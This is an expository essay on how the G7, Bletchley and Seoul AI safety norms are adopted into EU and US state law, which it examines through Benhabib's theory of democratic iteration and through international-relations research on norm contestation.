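# How international AI safety norms are adopted and revised in national law

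## The shared safety norms and the routes into national law

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how companies and governments should handle the most capable AI systems. The main ones appear in three texts. The G7 group of large economies published a code of conduct in October 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration at Bletchley Park in England a few days later, and sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of these texts is law. A company that ignores them may damage its reputation or lose customers, but no official can fine it until a legislature, regulator or court adopts the norm. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since done so, though their rules all differ.

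A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is law. A law needs a body with the authority to make it, a definition of who must obey it, and a means for officials to act against those who don't. Either can exist without the other. AI companies were publishing safety policies before any statute required them to, and every legal system has laws that hardly anyone follows. Lawyers use the term soft law for written commitments that carry no legal penalty for breach, and all three of the 2023–24 texts are soft law.

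### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The norms concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes narrower systems with comparably harmful abilities. The companies at Seoul left the narrower systems out of their definition.

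The Bletchley governments called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals or downloads it can run it in any country with enough hardware. A company that keeps the file to itself can still sell access over the internet. The harms also cross borders. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across the major operating systems used in hospitals and banks everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the episode. A government's strict rules at home give limited protection if the developer is based in a country with none.

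A definition that moves with the state of the art is fine for a declaration but works badly in a statute, because a company has to know whether the rules will apply before it spends the money to train a model. Legislators have mostly settled on a compute threshold, under which a rule covers any model whose training takes more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications performed in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's legislators set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

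A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, performs 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. It would reach 10²⁵ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, and 10²⁶ in about 116 days. CSIS mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations *per second*, which measures a machine's speed. The legal thresholds count the total operations over the whole training run, so a developer can't stay below them by training slowly.

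Compute is only a stand-in for danger, though. Developers keep getting more ability out of each operation, so a model below the threshold next year may outperform one above it today. European regulators can bring a smaller model under the rules by designating it directly. In US bills, as CSIS notes, legislators have often added a second test, such as the developer's revenue or the cost of the training run, which mainly serves to exempt small companies.

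### Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is the earliest and broadest of the shared norms. It lists eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. Under the code, developers should use both their own staff and outside testers to test systems at several points before release. The tests should cover risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also report publicly on each significant new release, share information about incidents, and protect their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). Other actions concern watermarking, copyright, the climate crisis and digital literacy. The code says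 nobody should develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but it gives no method for telling when a risk is substantial.

The G7 governments described the code as voluntary guidance for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and they expected different jurisdictions to implement it differently. So from the beginning, they saw national law as the next step. When the G7 leaders welcomed the code, they also promised to review and update it as the technology changed (G7, 2023).

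The Bletchley Declaration has a much wider membership. China and the United States both endorsed it, as did Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They agreed to little that anyone could check. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The governments also undertook to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop risk-based policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Because of that last phrase, a state that regulates frontier models very differently from its neighbours, or does not yet regulate them, can still claim to be acting within the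 declaration.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit are far more exact. They are separate from the governments' own statements, which include the leaders' text adopted by ten countries and the EU (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024, Australian government copy). According to the copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the sixteen original signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

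Eight numbered paragraphs set out what that involves. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep the risk below them. It also writes down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no mitigation is sufficient, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The later paragraphs cover accountability. The company must keep these commitments, give named people the responsibility and resources for doing so, report publicly on its progress, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking.

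The companies kept considerable discretion. They choose their own thresholds and may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. CSIS thinks the wording probably resulted from repeated negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit, which would explain this discretion. The text is a promise that gives no official the power to inspect or punish. AGORA, a legal database, classifies it as "proposed" rather than enacted.

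### The safety framework and the four duties

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what point it acts, and how. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks, and four others had joined the original sixteen Seoul signatories.

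Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company may not then deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Capability thresholds like these determine when a developer must act on a particular model, while compute thresholds determine whether a law covers the developer at all.

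All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds of this kind, and eight state conditions for halting development, which is the most expensive Seoul commitment to keep.

When CSIS compared nine documents on frontier AI in 2026, four duties turned up in every one of them. The developer must:

- write a safety framework and put it into practice;
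- publish it, with redactions if necessary;
- assess the risks that its models pose;
- take measures to mitigate those risks.

CSIS calls this an emerging global baseline, though the sample is thinner than that phrase suggests. Six of the nine documents are US state bills, of which one was vetoed and two were still some way from passing in mid-2026. The other three are the Seoul commitments themselves, a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators, and a chapter of the EU's code of practice. No Asian statute is included. The duties resemble company practice because, CSIS finds, the more demanding US bills failed while the ones close to what companies already did became law. The four duties can also cover quite different dangers. The current US bills define a catastrophe as at least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas EU regulators also count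 large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

### The treaty route

The traditional way to turn an international norm into national law is a treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, but signing mostly shows that they intend to ratify it. Ratification binds the state, and usually follows parliamentary approval. The treaty's effect in national law then depends on the country's constitution. In the Netherlands, a treaty provision that is precise enough takes effect directly, and judges can apply it over a conflicting statute. In Britain, a ratified treaty binds the government towards other states but doesn't change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. American courts apply some treaty provisions directly and others only after Congress has legislated.

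The one binding AI treaty of this general kind is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China or South Korea.

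Ratification has been slow. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe had recorded no others by 26 November. As the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If these came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

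Even then, the convention would do little about frontier models, because it contains no compute threshold, no category for the most capable models and no duty to publish a safety framework. It requires states to adopt measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use AI. For other private activity, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). Norway formally declared that it would apply the obligations, while Ukraine declared that it would take other measures. Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's negotiation within a human rights organisation. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention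 on AI* (2024), published in Opinio Juris, argues that the lack of clarity on private actors undermines legal certainty, and that this is more serious because private companies do so much of the development.

The exclusions limit the convention even more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists national security, national defence, and research and development on systems not yet available for use. The research exclusion does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the Seoul companies promised to look for severe risks before release, and a lab can run a powerful model internally for months during that time.

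The EU also passed its statute before ratifying the convention, the reverse of the textbook order. Its legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, almost two years before the ratification, and in its declaration the EU undertook to apply the convention to private companies by implementing that Act. A frontier developer in Europe has the same duties today as it would without the convention.

### Routes without a treaty

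A legislature can copy soft law into a statute. This route is quick because it needs no other country's agreement, but nothing keeps the resulting law consistent with laws elsewhere. At Seoul, the companies undertook to publish a safety framework. Under California's S.B. 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The Seoul text already contained most of this, including the promise to adhere to the framework, but the statute makes these commitments legal duties. The state can now hold a company to its framework, though the company still writes most of its own rules.

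In co-regulation, legislators set a broad duty by statute and leave the detail to a negotiated code. The EU has paired its AI Act with a code of practice, whose signatories must, for example, define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one higher than their model has reached. Officials can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute, which is an advantage in regulating AI. The drawback is that everyone who negotiates the code, including companies, helps decide what the law requires.

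Agencies and ministries can also publish guidance without a new statute. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government issued recommended safety processes, and six companies published their own safety policies alongside them. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* states that the processes "do not represent government policy that must be enacted". Such guidance gains force only indirectly, for instance if a regulator with enforcement powers later uses it to judge whether a company met an existing duty.

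Judges can also adopt a norm. If someone sues a developer for negligence after an attacker has used its model to cause harm, the court has to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and the lawyers can offer the Seoul commitments and the company's own safety framework as evidence. Where a statute is ambiguous, judges in many countries also prefer a reading that fits the treaties their state has ratified. Courts can do this without a vote in parliament, but only when somebody has the standing and the money to bring a case, and in a negligence case the harm has usually already happened.

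## How a democracy takes over a shared norm and changes it

However a norm enters national law, people live under a rule that began outside their own lawmaking. California's legislators, for example, have turned much of what companies promised in the Seoul commitments into a legal duty, though the state's voters did not choose those companies. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib developed a theory of how a democracy can adopt such rules and still govern itself. In a process she calls democratic iteration, a polity restates a universal norm in its own terms through public argument, and so changes it. She developed the theory for human rights, so applying it to AI safety duties extends it.

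### Universal norms and self-government

*Reclaiming Universalism* (Benhabib, 2004) begins with Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi genocide of the Jews. Israeli agents captured him in 1960. A crime normally involves breaking a law, but the state Eichmann served had ordered the killing. Anyone who charged him with crimes against humanity had to assume a law that ranked above that state's own.

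Benhabib calls norms of this kind cosmopolitan. A cosmopolitan norm is meant to apply to, or protect, every person, whatever their country. Most international norms arise from treaties and concern what states owe each other. Cosmopolitan norms may also start in a treaty, but they protect individuals as human beings, so they can bind a state even against its government's wishes. Benhabib dates the shift towards them to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

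In democratic theory, citizens should obey the law because they made it through their representatives. If that is right, it's unclear how a norm from elsewhere could bind them. Strong liberals answer that a people should commit itself in advance to a list of rights that no majority may touch. Strong democrats reply that the people must be able to reopen the list. Benhabib thinks both have a point, since majorities do pass unjust laws, but a limit that nobody may discuss looks a lot like rule by outsiders. She says democracies can never fully resolve this "paradox of democratic legitimacy" and can only soften it by repeatedly debating their commitments to rights and to self-government.

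In the second part of the paradox, a people that makes its own laws also decides who belongs to it, and those it excludes must live with a decision they had no vote on. Benhabib's usual example is foreign residents. More democracy can't remove this problem, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate.

### How repetition changes a norm

The word "iteration" comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that repeating a term always changes its meaning a little, because the setting is new. Benhabib adapts the idea for law. Unlike language, law usually has an original, such as a constitution or a declaration, that people treat as authoritative and can compare later uses against.

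A court, a legislature or a protest movement then invokes that text in a situation its drafters did not foresee, and has to decide what it means there. This interpretation is added to the accepted ones, and the next people to invoke the text start from all of them. If citizens stop finding new uses for the text, or the new uses stop making sense to them, the original text loses its authority.

Many countries have adopted religious freedom and adapted it in their own way. England, Germany and the United States all accept it as a universal right, but England still has an established church, and the German state collects a church tax for recognised denominations. Americans separate church and state and still argue over where the line between them is.

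Benhabib, in *The Future of Democratic Sovereignty and Transnational Law*, explains such differences by separating the concept of a human right from a conception of it. The concept is abstract, and somebody has to give it content before anyone can apply it. She argues that only self-government can make the resulting variation legitimate. If a ruler decides alone that religious freedom is compatible with closing certain temples, the worshippers can't contest the decision, and the country's version of the right reflects only the ruler's preference. Where people can speak, organise, vote and sue, the national version reflects their judgement, and they can correct it later. By this standard, a state without free public debate, such as China, could adopt a norm word for word and still not have a legitimate version of it.

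Citizens who have debated a norm and settled what it requires of them can see themselves as its authors as well as its subjects, even if they didn't write its wording.

### Successful and failed iterations

A government can hold a sham consultation or win a majority with false claims, so Benhabib needs a way to tell real iteration from manipulation. She takes it from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds in *Between Facts and Norms* that a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally constituted process of discussion and lawmaking. The legal condition rules out assent given from fear or ignorance, because the law must already guarantee citizens the freedom to speak and take part.

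No real statute wins everyone's assent, so the test is whether everyone *could* assent under fair conditions. Nobody can observe that directly, so an observer has to look at the conditions themselves: who was able to speak, whether the winning side gave reasons that the losers could accept as reasons, and whether the losers can reopen the question. A law can therefore meet the test to a greater or lesser degree, and two fair-minded people may disagree about the same law.

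Benhabib calls successful iterations "jurisgenerative", or law-creating, a word she borrows from the American legal scholar Robert Cover. In his 1983 article *Nomos and Narrative*, Cover distinguished law as power from law as meaning. Officials control how a law is enforced but not what people take it to mean, because religious communities, political movements and many others also supply meanings. Cover saw judges mainly as destroyers of these rival meanings, and called their work "jurispathic", or law-killing. Berman (2026) points out in *Why International and Transnational Law Is Not a Threat to Democracy* that every final legal decision is jurispathic to some extent, since it picks one reading and rejects the rest. Benhabib's use of "jurisgenerative" is more hopeful, and owes a lot to Frank Michelman, a later legal scholar who connected the word to the idea that citizens write their own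 laws.

Benhabib uses "jurisgenerative" somewhat inconsistently. In one passage of the 2004 lectures, she allows that jurisgenerative processes can be "sterile, legalistic, or populistic". Later in the lectures, she treats jurisgenerative politics as a subset of democratic iterations, those in which excluded groups or the wider citizenry give a right new meaning. In this second, more useful sense, jurisgenerative politics is democratic iteration that succeeds in creating new legal meaning which the people bound by it can regard as their own. An iteration falls short if the parties merely bargain for advantage and learn nothing, if it gets stuck on legal technicalities, or if a frightened majority violates a minority's rights.

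The French dispute over headscarves is her example of a mixed result. In 1989 a headmaster in the town of Creil barred three Muslim girls from class for covering their heads. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, advised that pupils could wear religious signs unless these were ostentatious or put pressure on others, and left schools to decide whether they were. The education minister tightened the rules in 1994, and in February 2004 the National Assembly voted by 494 to 36 to ban religious symbols in public schools.

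France had debated the question for fifteen years and settled it by an overwhelming vote of elected representatives. Benhabib still considers the outcome unfair, partly because hardly anyone had asked the girls what they meant by wearing the scarf. She does see one gain, though it is a modest one for pupils who have to take off their scarves at school. Supporters of the ban had to defend it as good for everyone in France, and their opponents can hold them to that. Benhabib (2006), in *Another Cosmopolitanism*, describes this as a higher "threshold of justification" for excluding people.

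### Voting rights for foreigners in Germany

Benhabib's most detailed success story concerns local elections in Germany. In February 1989 legislators in the state of Schleswig-Holstein gave the vote in municipal and district elections to foreigners who had lived there for at least five years and were citizens of Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden or Switzerland. They chose these countries because all six already let foreign residents vote locally. The city-state of Hamburg passed a similar law for its foreign residents.

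A group of 224 conservative members of the federal parliament challenged the Schleswig-Holstein law, with the federal government's support, and the Constitutional Court struck it down on 31 October 1990. Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people. The judges held that "the people" meant the German people at every level of government, from the village council upwards. Citizens belonged to a "political community of fate" and had to live with the consequences of their votes, while foreigners could always go home.

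Schleswig-Holstein's parliament, by contrast, had argued that the Basic Law set up a democracy of human beings, which could not permanently divide its residents into a governing people and a class of subjects. The judges rejected the idea that public decisions draw their authority from the people they affect. But they said the legislature could bring the electorate closer to the population living in Germany by changing the citizenship law.

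The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, created a citizenship of the European Union, with the right to vote and stand in local elections in whichever member state one lived. German legislators had to change the constitution to make room for this right, and in December 1992 they amended Article 28 of the Basic Law to let citizens of other Community countries take part in county and municipal elections. Benhabib writes that the treaty overrode the court's decision, but this leaves out the amendment, which made an exception to the judges' reading of "the people" and kept that reading in place for everyone else. Once Sweden had joined the EU, only the Norwegians and the Swiss among Schleswig-Holstein's six nationalities still could not vote in local elections. Turkish residents, a far larger group, gained nothing from the treaty.

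Their chance came through the citizenship law, as the judges had suggested. Hamburg's lawyers had told the court that foreigners of the second and third generation were *Inländer* (roughly, people of this country) who merely lacked citizenship. This way of speaking spread during the 1990s, and politicians began to refer to "co-citizens of foreign origin". Under a new citizenship law that took effect in January 2000, children born in Germany to long-settled foreign parents became German at birth, though they had to choose between their two nationalities in their early twenties.

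The sequence fits the theory well. Each side appealed to the same principle, that state authority comes from the people. By 2000 that principle covered many people it had excluded in 1990. Even the court's rejection of the first attempt helped, because the judges told legislators where to try next.

It is less clear how much of the change came from public argument. The two states had wanted to let foreign residents vote without citizenship, and that right came through a treaty that governments negotiated for the whole of Europe. The German debate led instead to easier access to citizenship. Benhabib shows that the debate came before the reform and that legislators drew on its language, but not that the reform would have failed without it. The foreign residents never had a vote on the matter, so the second part of her paradox remained even as the electorate grew.

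Benhabib's other main example of success comes from the Canadian province of Ontario and involves people from outside the country. Ontario's law on private arbitration allowed families to settle disputes under religious rules, and in 2003 a Muslim organisation announced that it would offer binding arbitration under Islamic law. The Canadian Council of Muslim Women campaigned against the plan with help from Women Living Under Muslim Laws, an international network whose members knew how such family codes worked for women in other countries. In 2005 the province's premier promised to end religious arbitration of family disputes, and legislators did so the following year, for all faiths. The network supplied evidence and contacts, while the Canadian women argued the case as a matter of equality under Canadian law.

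### Objections to the theory

Critics closer to Derrida object that Benhabib stops the process where it suits her. If every repetition alters meaning, they argue, universal principles should change too. Benhabib lets the interpretation of a principle change, but says its validity must rest on "independent normative grounds" and not on the outcome of public debate. The critics conclude that she has taken the most important questions out of politics. They make a similar complaint about her picture of the citizen. In the headscarf affair, she assumes the girls could have explained themselves if anyone had asked, but the dispute was partly about what counts as a free agent.

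Benhabib has a good reply to the first complaint. Without any universal principles, she could not say that the French ban was a mistake, or that a law stripping a minority of its rights was anything worse than another variation. These principles are not timeless, since she thinks the prohibition on crimes against humanity was a new moral fact that people created after an unprecedented crime. The list of principles can therefore grow, and conceptions of each can vary.

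This reply is incomplete because somebody still has to decide where a concept ends and a conception begins. French legislators could describe their ban as simply the French conception of religious freedom. To resist this, Benhabib has to fall back on procedure and ask whether the people affected could take part as equals. Equal participation is then the one principle she can't open to revision, because she needs it to judge every other revision. The critics are right that her theory has such a principle, though stopping there seems reasonable.

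Some critics also suspect her of assuming that iterations tend towards progress, but her comments on Turkey count against this. In *Report on the battle for greater openness in Turkey*, written for the magazine *Dissent*, she says some legal reforms there, since overturned, could have led to a wider debate about discrimination or, just as easily, to repression of less observant Muslims.

Yonah and Dahan (2008), in *Benhabib on Democratic Iterations in a Global Order*, object to Benhabib's account of the real world more than to her philosophy. No world government enforces cosmopolitan norms, and Benhabib argued in 2004 that their authority comes from "the democratic power of global civil society", meaning movements and associations that work across borders. Yonah and Dahan doubt both her description of the global order and her hopes for this civil society. They argue that globalisation has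 weakened states somewhat, but that states still have considerable power and do much to decide where globalisation goes.

Benhabib can accept much of this. Her lectures already describe states as the main signatories and enforcers of human rights treaties. By 2006 she had also narrowed her answer on authority to "democratic forces within global civil society", which leaves out transnational groups that are not democratic. Her fullest reply, *The new sovereigntism and transnational law* (Benhabib, 2016), distinguishes the sovereignty of the state from that of the people. A human rights court may reduce state sovereignty while increasing popular sovereignty. Her example is *Hirst v the United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated their rights. The ruling limited what Parliament could do, in favour of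 people whom Parliament had shut out of elections.

The facts of the German and Ontario cases, however, support Yonah and Dahan. Campaigners and an international network changed what people were arguing about, but a parliament or a provincial government had to act before anyone's legal position changed. The British case also supports them. Parliament never passed a law giving convicted prisoners the vote, and the government eventually satisfied the Council of Europe with small administrative changes.

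### AI safety duties as a test of the theory

Benhabib's own distinctions are the best argument against extending the theory to frontier AI. In an essay on the decline of state sovereignty, published in Portuguese as *O declínio da soberania ou a emergência*, she argues that human rights norms strengthen popular sovereignty, while many other kinds of law that have spread beyond national borders, often along with global capital, undermine it. The Seoul commitments resemble the second group. They came from large companies and gave individuals nothing to claim. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot invoke them as an asylum seeker can invoke the Refugee Convention against a state that has ratified it.

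Benhabib's idea that the people bound by a law should be able to see themselves as its authors also fits AI safety duties badly. These duties bind a handful of AI developers, who did help to write the rules. The public, whom the rules are supposed to protect, had much less say. A legislature that copies company practice into a statute may only be ratifying a bargain, and Benhabib says that bargaining alone involves no "normative learning". CSIS found that the successful US bills were the ones close to existing company practice, which gives this worry some support.

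There is a case for counting the Seoul text as a cosmopolitan norm, even though it has no legal force and lists duties but no rights. Norms normally have weak beginnings. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force when governments adopted it, and Benhabib counts soft law as part of the human rights regime. The duties in the Seoul text protect people in every country, so they could be restated in cosmopolitan form as a claim each person has that nobody should expose them to a danger of mass death without taking precautions and explaining those precautions.

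Benhabib's ethics supports this reading, because it starts from the principle that we owe reasons to everyone our actions may affect, whichever side of a border they live on. A developer in San Francisco that releases a dangerous model may harm people in Nairobi or São Paulo, who have no vote in California. Foreign residents of Kiel and Hamburg also bore the consequences of decisions they had no vote on, though on a much smaller scale. Germany could narrow this gap by admitting more people to citizenship, but California can't do that for the rest of the world. Even exemplary democratic iteration there would therefore leave most of the affected people without a voice.

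On balance, the theory fits how these norms were adopted better than how they originated. The governments and companies at the summits left "severe risk" abstract, and legislators have since defined it differently, with the EU covering a wider range of harms than the American bills. The two versions look very much like two conceptions of one concept. On Benhabib's view, the difference is legitimate if citizens on each side could argue about it and change it, which depends on how each statute or code came about.

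Berman lists AI regulation among the problems that no single legal system can handle. He favours procedures that make officials consider every comment on a proposed rule, let affected outsiders intervene in a case, or leave room for local variation. He also warns that a transnational rule that lets powerful corporations escape local law would be undemocratic by any reasonable definition. A statute could do well by these criteria even if the summit text behind it was negotiated in private.

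A harder problem for the theory is that iteration requires an original that people treat as authoritative, and the summit text doesn't yet have that standing. The German judges and the Schleswig-Holstein parliament disagreed about almost everything, but both accepted that the Basic Law bound them. The Seoul commitments are recent, and even the companies that made them are largely free to depart from them. If legislators leave one of the commitments out of a bill, their opponents can complain that the law would require less of companies than the companies promised, but they can't yet say that the legislators violated a principle they were bound to uphold.

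## When dispute strengthens a norm and when it weakens it

Whether the Seoul commitments gain the authority they now lack or stop being taken seriously, people will argue about which models they cover, how much a company must publish, and whether any of the commitments should become law. Political scientists who study norms between states disagree about how such arguments affect a norm. Early researchers tended to treat dispute over an established norm as a sign of decay. The best current answer is that the effect depends on what the dispute is about.

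### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners try to persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. If enough do, the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other governments follow, often without any pressure at home, because they want to look like respectable members of international society. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it, just as few people today argue about whether women should vote.

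A cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, and it matters which ones do. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the support of countries that make them. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The land mine ban gained support much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December, although the United States did not.

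Finnemore and Sikkink knew that new norms meet fierce resistance and that many never spread, but their model hardly allows for dispute after the cascade. If a fully established norm is one that nobody discusses, renewed discussion looks like a step backwards. Ryder McKeown drew that conclusion in 2009 from the American debate on torture, arguing that a public challenge always weakens a norm somewhat, even if its defenders do well. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, keeps the life cycle but drops this assumption. In her version, people still dispute internalised norms, and a fourth stage, regression, covers norms that become obsolete, change or are replaced.

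One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples suggests that dispute can be a sign that a norm is healthy. In the 1990s the US government explained why it felt it had to keep land mines in South Korea. They point out that it would have had nothing to explain if it hadn't recognised a norm against land mines.

### Access and adaptation

Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, treats dispute as a source of legitimacy. People from different countries interpret the same words in the light of different experience, so they are likely to disagree about a norm even if they all accept it. Some refuse to follow it, while others criticise it and try to change what it requires. Wiener argues that a norm gains legitimacy when everyone with a stake in it has regular opportunities to challenge it in this way.

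The people affected by a norm often have little say in it. Ministers who negotiate a treaty on sustainable fishing can shape its text, but a fisher who is given a quota and a minimum mesh size for the nets can only obey the rules or break them. Wiener expects conflict to rise as people have less access to shaping the rules. She proposes involving those affected at the level between the broad goal and the detailed rule, where governments work out principles such as precaution. In frontier AI, the safety framework sits at roughly that level, between the goal of preventing catastrophe and a compute threshold.

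Wiener explains why people should be able to dispute norms, but she explains less well which norms survive dispute. A norm could be fair and much discussed, yet widely ignored. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, object that scholars of her school never say when dispute stops helping.

Norms also change when they are brought into a place that has its own rules. Acharya calls this localisation in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits what people there already believe and do. He takes the idea from the history of Southeast Asia, whose rulers borrowed Hindu ideas of a universal sovereign because these raised their own standing. They kept the older belief that a ruler had innate spiritual power, and left out whatever would have upset the existing order.

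Acharya uses localisation to explain why ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, accepted one foreign proposal in the 1990s and largely refused another. The first was a European idea of common security, which local supporters recast as "cooperative security". Members stood to gain from it because it gave ASEAN a central place in a new security forum for the Asia-Pacific. The second proposal, that members deal with problems inside each other's borders, clashed with ASEAN's core rule of non-interference and led to only a few weak measures. Acharya finds that localisation is most likely where local rules are still respected but no longer seem adequate, and where the people proposing the change have credibility at home.

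Unlike democratic iteration, localisation doesn't require public debate, and a small elite can carry it out. Through localisation, a national version of a norm may differ a good deal from the original without anyone having rejected it. Acharya explains how norms spread, but doesn't ask how many local versions a norm can have before it stops being one norm.

### Application and validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute. In applicatory contestation, people accept a norm but argue about whether it covers a given situation and what it requires there. In validity contestation, which the 2013 paper calls "justificatory", they argue about whether the norm should bind anyone. In their account, applicatory contestation usually strengthens a norm, while validity contestation tends to weaken it.

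Disputes over how a rule applies are unavoidable because nobody who drafts one can foresee every case. Settling such a dispute clarifies what the rule means, and even the losing side has argued on the assumption that the rule is valid. These disputes are most common where a norm is abstract and where it requires an action rather than prohibiting one. The duty to write and follow a safety framework fits both descriptions, so a lot of argument about what it requires would be normal.

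Judging whether a norm has grown stronger or weaker requires a measure. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as the actors bound by it still describe breaches as breaches and compliance stays comparatively high. In later work they call this robustness. They give no figure for "comparatively high" because the level varies from norm to norm. Either condition can mislead on its own. If every government condemned torture but practised it in secret, the first condition would hold but the norm would be worth little. Perfect compliance with a rule that nobody had any reason to break would not show whether people accepted it.

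A dispute may be weakening a norm if it shifts from how the norm applies to whether the norm is valid, or if it never settles, even for a while. Even an endless argument about application can ruin a norm, because if nobody knows what the norm requires, nobody can point to a breach.

### The responsibility to protect and the whaling moratorium

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann tested the argument on two norms that other scholars thought were close to collapse. One was the responsibility to protect, which UN member states adopted by consensus at a summit in 2005. Under this norm, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so, and the Security Council should act if a state fails badly.

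Governments have argued about the responsibility to protect since they adopted it in 2005. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the ruling generals refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister said the norm applied. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made clear that the norm doesn't cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for mass harm. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and governments then disputed whether protecting civilians could extend to overthrowing the regime. Brazil responded with a proposal for "responsibility while protecting". Throughout these disputes, hardly any government denied that states owe their people protection, and in 2009 a large majority in the General Assembly declined to reopen the 2005 text.

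This is good evidence that governments still accepted the norm, but the evidence that they complied with it is much weaker. Russia and China vetoed resolutions on Syria while the Syrian government was killing its own citizens, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concede that states apply the norm inconsistently. They reply that other governments criticise the inconsistency, which shows that breaches are still recognised as breaches. This criticism is evidence of acceptance, but their definition also includes compliance.

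The whaling case had the opposite outcome. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, with exceptions for indigenous communities and for science, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The early disputes were about the exceptions. The Makah, an indigenous people in the north-western United States, wanted a quota although they had not hunted whales for seventy years. Japan kept killing whales for what it called research. Both insisted they were acting within the rules.

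During the 1990s the whaling countries began to attack the ban itself. Its supporters had defended it as a temporary measure until scientists knew how many whales there were, and some species, such as the minke whale, turned out not to be endangered. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling took the same side because they objected to Western campaigners deciding what the rest of the world could eat. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006.

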